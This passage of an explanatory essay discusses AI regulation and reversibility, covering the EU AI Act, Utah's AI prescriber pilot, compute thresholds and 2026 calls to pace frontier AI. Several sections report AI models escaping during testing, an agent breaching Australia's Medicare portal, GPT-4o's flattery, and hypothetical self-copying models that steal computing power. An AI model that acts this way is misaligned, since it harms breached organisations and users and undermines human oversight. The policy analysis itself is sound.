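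Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over escapes during testing. The Act's introductory text supports a broad exemption, because it says the law should respect scientific freedom and not undermine research.

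The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, as the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya shows, and this exclusion could be read to include what happened on Hugging Face's computers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face.

The Commission's case would be easier to make if a model was already in service when it escaped. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. On that reading, the Act would cover a model that engineers already rely on for daily work, but not one still in its first tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

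The exemption's wording seems to favour the companies for a model that nobody had yet put to use. The exemption doesn't excuse a break-in, because other EU laws still apply to research. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Act's strongest powers begin only at release, even though a model can now do damage before then. Better security in the laboratory would do more about that damage than withdrawal from the market, which is an odd remedy for a model that was never on it.

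### Utah's staged oversight of an AI prescriber

Regulators can also plan for correction before a system is in wide use, by starting with close supervision and relaxing it as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

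Doctors must approve every prescription the AI makes for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, they review its decisions afterwards. From then on, they check only a weekly sample. In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, but later reviews can only limit the harm and prevent a repeat.

The reviews are more likely to catch a common fault than a rare one. If a fault affects a share *p* of prescriptions, the probability that *n* reviewed prescriptions include at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table assumes that doctors recognise every example they see and, for illustration, that the weekly sample contains 20 prescriptions.

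| Share of prescriptions with the fault | Found in the first 100 | Found in the first 500 | Found in one weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The first 500 patients should therefore expose any common fault, but a rare one could easily go undetected into the third stage. Suppose the AI then writes 200 prescriptions a week and a new fault affects 1% of them. Doctors checking 20 a week would take about five weeks on average to find the first faulty prescription, and by then about ten patients would have received one.

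That may be acceptable for acne creams, because most bad reactions clear up when the patient stops using the cream. Utah also allows another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, and some mistakes with these could do more harm. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that can damage the liver before the patient feels ill.

The schedule is also vulnerable to model updates, however many patients it covers. If Nolla changes its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the new version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and had to withdraw the last one. A cautious regulator would return to full review after a large update, or whenever the weekly sample revealed a serious mistake.

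Still, the pilot is a practical response to the Collingridge dilemma. Utah will learn about the system's faults while few people depend on it and the treatments are mild. If the results are bad, the state can end the pilot, and patients can go back to seeing a doctor.

### Late disclosure, escaped agents and downloaded models

Everyone who used ChatGPT that April weekend could see the flattery, but a break-in by an AI agent may be visible only to the provider and the victim, and the victim may miss it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

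The delay matters even if little harm came of this breach. Until officials knew about it, they couldn't examine what the agent had reached or warn anyone affected. A provider that keeps an incident to itself also decides alone how serious it is, although the people at risk may judge the danger differently. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to European authorities without undue delay, but that would not have guaranteed Australia a warning.

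A hosted agent is usually easy to switch off once somebody notices what it is doing, but switching it off won't retrieve data it has copied or repair a system it has altered. An agent can also do a great deal before people notice. OpenAI took two days to recognise a fault in a chatbot, even though it was talking openly to millions of people. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into limiting what agents can reach beforehand, for instance by giving them only the passwords a task requires.

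Downloaded models are even harder to correct or withdraw. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," the marketing writer Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o rollback, according to the Marketing AI Institute, which he founded. He is right about the copies, but he overstates the problem for a fault like flattery, because the developer could publish a corrected version and most companies that had built apps on the model would have good reason to switch.

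Persuading users to install a corrected version of a model fails when they want the fault. Someone who uses a downloaded image model to undress people in photographs has no reason to install a version that refuses. The European Commission could tell the developer to stop offering the old version in the EU, and could fine the developer for not complying, but the user's copy would still work. The authorities have to act against the conduct instead, by prosecuting people who make or share such images and requiring websites to remove them.

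## Early design choices, standards and limits on the speed of deployment

Once people have downloaded an AI model, its developer can't correct their copies. Developers therefore have to decide before release whether to keep that ability, usually without knowing what will need correcting. David Collingridge argued that because people can't foresee most of a new technology's effects, they should favour decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his test for such a decision: if it turns out to be wrong, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply", and people can put it right at little expense.

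### Choices that are cheap to correct

Some of the features that make mistakes expensive are visible from the start. Collingridge studied prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. According to Genus and Stirling, the warning signs he found included long construction times, large units, heavy spending in advance and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A city can close a faulty power station without losing its supply if it has twenty small ones, but not if it relies on a single enormous one. Small stations probably produce more expensive electricity, and the extra money pays for the ability to change course. When planners can't tell what a correction would cost, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

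Collingridge also described how a forecast can make a technology look unavoidable. An electricity company expects demand to grow, so it builds large power stations as a precaution. Power is then plentiful, customers use more of it, and the forecast comes true. He called this the hedging circle. In hindsight, the growth can easily look inevitable.

Finding mistakes quickly also depends on people being willing to look for them. Robert Kehoe was medical director of the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. In the 1930s he so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings set the accepted limit for safe exposure, which was wrong.

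Croy thinks Collingridge's advice undermines itself. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it takes the foresight that Collingridge says people lack. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for car exhaust, or known that it would be worth monitoring. Croy argues that people are rarely completely ignorant, and that if they were, they would have no reason to prefer any path and might as well choose at random. In 1990 engineers could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Croy would therefore settle for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct.

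He is right that a company can't use the advice to work out how much to spend. Often, though, people only need to compare two options. They can know that a hosted model will be easier to correct than an open-weight one without predicting what the model will do wrong. It is harder to judge whether the benefits of open release outweigh that advantage.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. Waiting a year means losing a tenth of the benefit.

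| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, and deploy only if it is good | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 | 31 |
| Deploy now, and undo a mistake for a total loss of 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 | 88 |

Waiting a year doubles the value of the decision if people learn the truth in that time, because they then avoid the loss of 500. If they learn nothing, they have given up a tenth of the benefit. If they can undo a mistake with little loss, they do better to start at once and see what happens. So waiting makes sense only if the decision is hard to reverse and people can learn something in the meantime.

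Neither has to be complete. If the year has only some chance, *q*, of exposing a bad technology, waiting is worth 31 + 50*q*, which is more than 40 when *q* is above 18%. Similarly, deploying at once is still better than waiting for certain knowledge if people can undo a mistake and lose less than 90 in total.

The example leaves out the fact that people often learn about a technology only by using it. Suppose they try it at a tenth of full scale for a year, can't undo that tenth, and learn from the trial whether the technology is good or bad. If it is good, they gain 1 in the first year and 90 afterwards. If it is bad, they lose 50. The trial is worth 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50 = 76.9, nearly as much as waiting a year and learning everything, and far more than waiting a year and learning nothing. Utah's pilot with the AI prescriber follows this logic, with the further advantage that the state can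 end it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, work out what a regulator should do when a firm learns about a technology both by doing and by waiting. In their model, the firm decides at each date how far to scale up the technology. Wider use reveals effects that a small trial would miss, but some side effects take years to appear however many people use it. Learning by doing can leave society stuck with a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

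The regulator is at a disadvantage because the firm may know things she doesn't. The firm is also more willing to gamble than society is, perhaps because it keeps a large share of the gains while others suffer much of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator caps how far a firm may scale up a technology by each date, and she revises the cap as evidence comes in. She sets it by working out how fast she would scale up the technology herself, using only the information she has. For example, she might allow 5% of a country's hospitals to use a system that diagnoses illness in the first year, 20% in the second and all of them in the third. If bad news arrived during the second year, she would keep the cap at 20%.

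Their first theorem is that this cap gives the best guarantee of any policy they consider, including taxes. The guarantee is the worst result society can get, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly it likes to gamble. The idea behind the proof is that if the firm knows no more than the regulator, she can't do better than hold it to her own plan. If the firm knows more, likes risk more than society does, and still chooses to stay below the cap, it has turned down a gamble, and society is on average better off for its caution.

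The paper's second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers this guarantee and that she would never have reason to replace later. If she had also promised firms a reward for scaling up to the cap, she would do better to cancel it partway through, because a firm with bad news could then stop early. A plain cap contains no such promise. This matters because companies behave differently when they expect a rule to be dropped.

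Both theorems make the strong assumptions that the technology can never be scaled back, that the regulator can observe its scale and enforce the cap, and that there is only one firm. Irreversibility made sense in the economists' earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which dealt with research: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". It also fits the release of open weights, but it fits hosted models much less well because a developer can withdraw them, as OpenAI did within days with a faulty version of GPT-4o. The right cap for a hosted model would therefore be looser than the economists' model implies. The assumption that the regulator can enforce the cap is even more demanding, because a cap in one country doesn't bind a rival in another.

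Delay can also give people time to prepare, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if such preparation gradually makes a dangerous technology safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap on AI should be, and they aren't sure that AI needs one yet. In 2023 a number of public figures signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A bad gamble can also turn out well. In the example above, deploying at once would turn out to be right nine times in ten, even though waiting was worth twice as much.

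### Why a faster technology might call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also favours gradual adoption, but in its model people learn only by waiting. Every sector of the economy can use a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

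In the main example, the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is 20%. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and each sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to abandon it. After *t* years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 0.2e^(−t/20) / (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8), which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. In this example, sectors should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, with full adoption after about 40 years.

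In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a new technology more slowly if it improves faster. When its annual growth is 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress increases the potential damage. And if the technology will be very valuable in the long run, a short delay gives up only a small part of that value. The result applies only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

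The delay of several decades depends heavily on the numbers in the example. If the disaster takes two years to appear on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption after about 12 years in the slower-growth case. The example also starts with a new technology that is no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost nothing in the first years. Postponing an AI system that already does a job better than the alternative would sacrifice more. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

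Their account of what happens without regulation depends less on these numbers. Firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also start with the wrong uses, since the most harmful ones can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from disinformation that harms democracy.

A tax could correct this if it charged each sector for the expected harm that its firms ignore, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate would slow adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a simpler policy, a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors where the technology could do little damage use it freely and makes the others wait until a set date. This is closer than a tax to what governments already do. The EU's AI Act, for example, also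 imposes stricter rules on high-risk uses.

If people learn from early use, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, that is a further reason to begin with the safer sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman left this possibility for later research.

### How the web moved to encrypted connections

Lock-in usually protects whatever design came first, but people can also use it to keep a better design in place. Getting everyone to switch is difficult, but the history of the web shows that it is sometimes possible long after a technology has spread everywhere.

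Web pages originally travelled across the internet as plain text, so whoever ran a café's Wi-Fi could read or alter the pages its customers visited. HTTPS, a standard dating from the mid-1990s, encrypts the connection and checks that the browser has reached the right site. For years, mainly banks and shops used it. In 2015, when billions of people were already online, it protected only about 30–45% of the pages loaded in Chrome, according to Google, the browser's maker. By around 2020 the share was 95–99%. In Firefox, which has different users, the share rose more slowly, from about half of page loads in January 2017 to 58% that June and 81% in February 2020.

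Several changes helped HTTPS spread. A website needs a digital certificate to use HTTPS, and owners used to have to buy one and renew it by hand. In December 2015 a non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, began offering free certificates to the public and automated the renewals. Google had already started ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In January 2017 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, credits the rise to free certificates, browser warnings and awareness campaigns. That is plausible, but these overlapped in time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

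The last few per cent of the move to HTTPS have been difficult. In 2022 Chrome added a setting that warns people before they open an unencrypted site, but users had to turn it on themselves, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Turn HTTPS on by Default for Public Sites*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026* reports that Google then planned to make the setting the default in two stages, in April and October 2026. People can still click past the warning, and Chrome doesn't keep repeating it for sites they visit often.

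The move to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, has been much slower. The older system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion (2^32) addresses, too few for all the world's devices. Engineers published the first IPv6 standard, with 2^128 addresses, in 1995. By Google's count, fewer than 1% of its users connected over IPv6 in mid-2012, about 10% at the start of 2016, and nearly half by 2025.

The main difference is how much early adopters gain. A site that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors immediately, whatever other sites do, because their browsers already support it. A network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4 too, since a device that uses only one system can't directly reach a device that uses only the other. The network pays to run both and gains little until most of the internet has switched. Network operators also found a substitute for IPv6 by letting many devices share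 a single IPv4 address.

HTTPS also had the advantage that a few browser makers could pressure millions of site owners. About two thirds of the world's web browsing is done in Chrome, so a small label in its address bar was enough to worry a shop or a newspaper. The result was good for users and no legislature had to vote for it, but a company with so much sway over a standard could also use that influence to make changes that mainly benefit itself.

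### Technical standards for AI

The EU is trying to write standards for AI while the technology is still changing quickly. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a company follows one that the EU has officially recognised, the authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Most companies will probably prefer this to devising their own proof of compliance, so the standards should work much like a default setting.

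In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they released the first of the main drafts, on quality management, for public comment and shortened their procedures to try to have the most important standards ready by the end of 2026. The next month the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, largely because the standards weren't ready. The rules would instead start by December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

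The delay leaves people without protections they were promised, but a rushed standard would have had problems too. A list of compulsory chatbot tests written in 2024 might well have left out flattery, since OpenAI didn't make it part of its launch decisions until after the trouble with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Standards that describe how a company must look for faults, report them and keep its tests up to date will probably stay useful longer than a fixed list.

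### Developing protective technologies first

People can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing down those that increase it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of a missile shield, which has very different effects depending on whether engineers build it before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

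Renewable energy shows that governments can speed up an alternative even when a harmful technology is already in use. They couldn't uninvent coal power, and hardly any would have gone without electricity, but they could pay for other sources of power. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Few people would have bought panels at the time without such help.

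The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total capacity has doubled. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2000 and 2022, or about ten doublings, which implies a fall in price of nearly 90% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). New solar power is now cheaper than new coal power in most of the world, so buyers can choose it for its price even if they don't care about the climate.

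Subsidies for a substitute don't remove the older technology by themselves. World demand for energy has kept growing, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. But renewable energy has made it far easier for governments to restrict coal, just as unleaded petrol made it far easier to restrict lead.

It is often less obvious which technology is safer than it was with solar panels. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that helpful and dangerous techniques are too closely related for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". As a current example, Nielsen says some people hope that brain implants or other ways of enhancing human intelligence would help protect humanity from a hostile AI, but these might also give dangerous people new abilities. An AI model that finds flaws in software can likewise help a company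 repair its programs or help a criminal break into them, so the order in which people get the model matters more than the model itself.

Some work is easier to recognise as protective. For example, it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from better methods of filtering dangerous biology out of training text. But Nielsen also warns that some technologies may be so destructive, and so difficult to defend against, that no protective technology would help and people would have to avoid developing them.

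### Rules that fix the wrong remedy

Early rules can be mistaken. In September 2026 the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argued in an essay that the US government's attempts to control technology have gone together with abuse, and used encryption as an example. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, summarises the essay as a history of attempts to control a core technology, followed by abuse of the controls. Neely, who advises companies on technology, himself concludes that when governments write rules before people agree on what can go wrong, the rules "tend to lock the wrong fix in place" and are very hard to remove.

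There is good evidence for this. New America, a Washington think tank, notes that the encryption controls of the 1990s left weak encryption in use for years and kept some companies out of foreign markets altogether. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* cites the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American law that requires environmental reviews of major federal projects. According to the essay, the law's drawbacks were clear almost from the beginning, but for decades politicians made little effort to improve it.

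AI may be especially prone to this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have particularly struggled to manage risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". For example, a rule about face recognition in police stations is much easier to get right than a rule about AI in general.

Sinofsky would rather rely on existing law. In an interview in *Steven Sinofsky*, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss whether that law already covers many of the risks that people attribute to AI. Neely thinks it does, and mentions laws on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure. Courts apply such laws mainly after someone has been harmed. That works well when compensation can repair most of the damage, but it would do little about the loss of 500 in the option-value example.

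Governments can also intervene in a technology without new rules. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reports. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the government was right to act on the risk it saw in Anthropic's model. But he told Fortune that officials had found they "only had one regulatory tool", export control. Legal experts have pointed out that it was not designed for this purpose.

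The government corrected its intervention quickly, and Fable 5 was back on the market in July. A law written in advance might have allowed a narrower response than a worldwide withdrawal, such as restricting the risky functions while officials investigated. Legislators can also apply Collingridge's advice to their own work by giving a rule an expiry date and stating what evidence would justify renewing it.

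### Lost benefits and sudden jumps

Even a well-designed rule has a drawback if it delays deployment. *Radical Optionality* explains part of the appeal of light regulation by comparing early AI rules to the heavy regulation of nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean power.

The value of waiting depends mainly on how likely a disaster is. In the option-value example, waiting doubled the expected value because the chance of a bad technology was 10%. If it were 1%, deploying now would be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 94, and waiting for certain knowledge only 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. The two choices are equal at a chance of about 2%. Two people could therefore agree on all the reasoning and still disagree about waiting because one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 5%, and for AI nobody can measure that chance.

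Another worry is that a pause leads to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose that AI systems become twice as capable every year, and that a government bans new releases for three years but lets research continue. When the ban ends, companies can release systems eight times as capable as the last ones people used. Nobody will have spent those three years learning how the public behaves with the systems in between. Something similar happened in geoengineering research, where papers multiplied after a prominent chemist broke the taboo on the subject.

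A cap that rises in steps avoids most of this, because companies have to release the intermediate systems first. Koh and Sanguanmoo's version would still allow some jumps, because it limits the total scale a firm may have reached by each date, and a firm that has held back can catch up with the cap all at once. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to limit the size of each jump.

The size of the jump also depends on what the government restricts. If it bans only the release of new models, companies can keep training better ones in private, and the gap between those and the models the public has seen will keep growing. A limit on training would leave less to release when it ended, although chips and research ideas would still accumulate.

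## Whether governments can still slow or halt frontier AI

No government can recall the open models that people have already downloaded. But nobody has yet trained the frontier models of 2028, and training them will take large numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and unusually skilled people, all of which governments can find. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines how long that will stay true. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to frontier development, but the paper addresses the narrower question of whether major governments could still prevent further development if they came to believe it was too dangerous.

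### What a halt would require

Barnett assumes that governments would rely on a training compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train one model. They would have to do five things:

1. Ban training runs above the threshold.
2. Gather all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. Track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
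4. Restrict research that would weaken the threshold, such as work on getting more capable models from less computation.
5. Let rival countries check that all of this is happening.

People could go on using existing models, which would make the plan cheaper and less unpopular. Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a finished model runs on only a few chips. Once a dangerous one exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips, and nobody could prove that its developer had deleted every copy.

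Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly. The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, a model that could substantially help to build such a model, and any model that someone could modify to do either. He treats today's models as safe enough to keep running. But AI companies already use their models for a growing share of their own research, so someone could accept his definition and conclude that the first dangerous models already exist. The plan would then need the harder kind of monitoring from the start.

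Governments with milder aims could also use much of this machinery. A government that wanted companies to train more slowly, or to use particular safety methods, would still have to know who was training what. A government that relied mainly on lawsuits after an accident would need far less of this machinery.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and he rates how hard each would be to reverse.

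| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Continued progress in training methods; new approaches that need far less training computation; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of models that can survive and copy themselves without human help |
| Difficult to reverse (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
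| Reversible (4) | Cheating on chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

The reversible entries are mostly political, while the nearly irreversible ones involve knowledge or copies. A new government can reverse a policy on inspections, but researchers won't forget a better training method once it has been widely read. These ratings are Barnett's own judgements. They fit the history of other technologies fairly well, although governments may find the political entries harder to reverse than he suggests. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals took decades to build, and the last of them has now expired.

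One pathway can also lead to another. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other 14 could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. The worst case is a dangerous model that can earn or steal computing power and copy itself to new machines. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

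Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear warning. That reasoning alone is a weak case for a halt, because it would have supported one equally well ten years ago. It is more persuasive for the modest preparations he recommends now, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. These keep a later halt possible without stopping anyone's work.

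### How a threshold wears away

Suppose a training run takes 100,000 chips today and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, the same result will take 100,000 / *r*^*t* of the same chips. The table covers the range of estimates Barnett cites, from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
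| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,704 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,235 | 10 | 1 |

The difference matters a great deal to an inspector. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A site that large would be visible to satellites and power companies. After four years at the threefold rate, the run would still need a data centre of moderate size. At the tenfold rate, it would need 14 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens.

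Governments would therefore have to keep lowering both the threshold and the size of the groups of chips they monitor. The draft treaty on which Barnett bases his plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group just small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for breaking the ban. If the computation needed to reach the same capability then fell threefold a year, after two years those 16 chips could match the result of that five-year run in under seven months.

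Someone cheating might also link several small groups of chips over the internet. Ten groups of 16 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about six months if the distance between them didn't slow them down. In practice it would slow them somewhat, but researchers at leading companies keep publishing better methods for this kind of distributed training. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a skilled adversary might hide the traffic.

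The table may exaggerate the problem, because it projects past rates of progress into a period when governments would be trying to slow that progress. Researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, so a limit on training would probably slow progress in methods as well. Barnett still thinks that governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

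### Who makes the chips

Governments have an unusual advantage for now, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. New manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature, so Barnett doesn't expect a cheap alternative to these factories soon.

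He considers new chips easier to track than those already sold. Even if most computing power stays in a few large data centres, chips hidden elsewhere could be enough for one large illegal training run. Governments might hide some themselves. A country that expected a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, and many countries would refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

Barnett recommends that manufacturers build location tracking into the next generation of chips, so that a chip stops working if it can't verify its location. Small customers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying hardware. He also favours export controls on chip-making machines, to keep production in a few countries. Such controls probably work for a time, but they give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually make production harder to track.

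### The calls to slow down in 2026

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as many have, but some of their employees have pushed for it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed these three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute.

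Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a call for a slower pace on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws two months later.

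On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He would let the government block training or releases. But he calls stopping or pausing development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", so he wants much less than Barnett's institute does.

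The speed limit would forbid a company to use a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. To see why such a short wait could matter, suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because that model helps build it. The table shows how long five models would take. It also shows how many waiting periods fit into a year, which limits the number of generations even if building took no time.

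| Wait before a model may help build the next | Fifth model finished after | Most waiting periods in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months | No limit |
| 14 days | 13.5 months | 26 |
| 60 days | 19.5 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 23.5 months | 4 |

Without a wait, each model arrives faster than the last, until people have no time to study one before the next appears. A wait makes little difference to the first models, but it sets a minimum interval between models that AI help cannot shorten. The real delay would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company was complying, since the same model might be writing ordinary software in one window and training code in another. This is a good reason for Amodei's other proposal, to put independent evaluators inside the companies.

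Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals, though Amodei said the period might grow. This illustrates how competition limits the wait a company will adopt alone, and it supports his view that a rule has to bind everyone.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a different proposal the same day. In OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for building smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the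 safeguard requirement, which could stop a company that couldn't meet it. It is fairer to the capability limits, because the memo describes them as "evolving" and a limit that can always move might never stop anything.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but businesses that make many small custom models can't. In September he had already argued that product liability should discipline AI, rather than official approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure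 their tech is safe*).

A training compute threshold would answer much of the complaint about small businesses. Adapting an open model with 30 billion parameters to a company's own documents, using a billion tokens of text, takes about 6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10^20 operations, which is less than two millionths of the 10^26 in China's draft export rules. A law with a threshold near 10^26 would not apply to such businesses.

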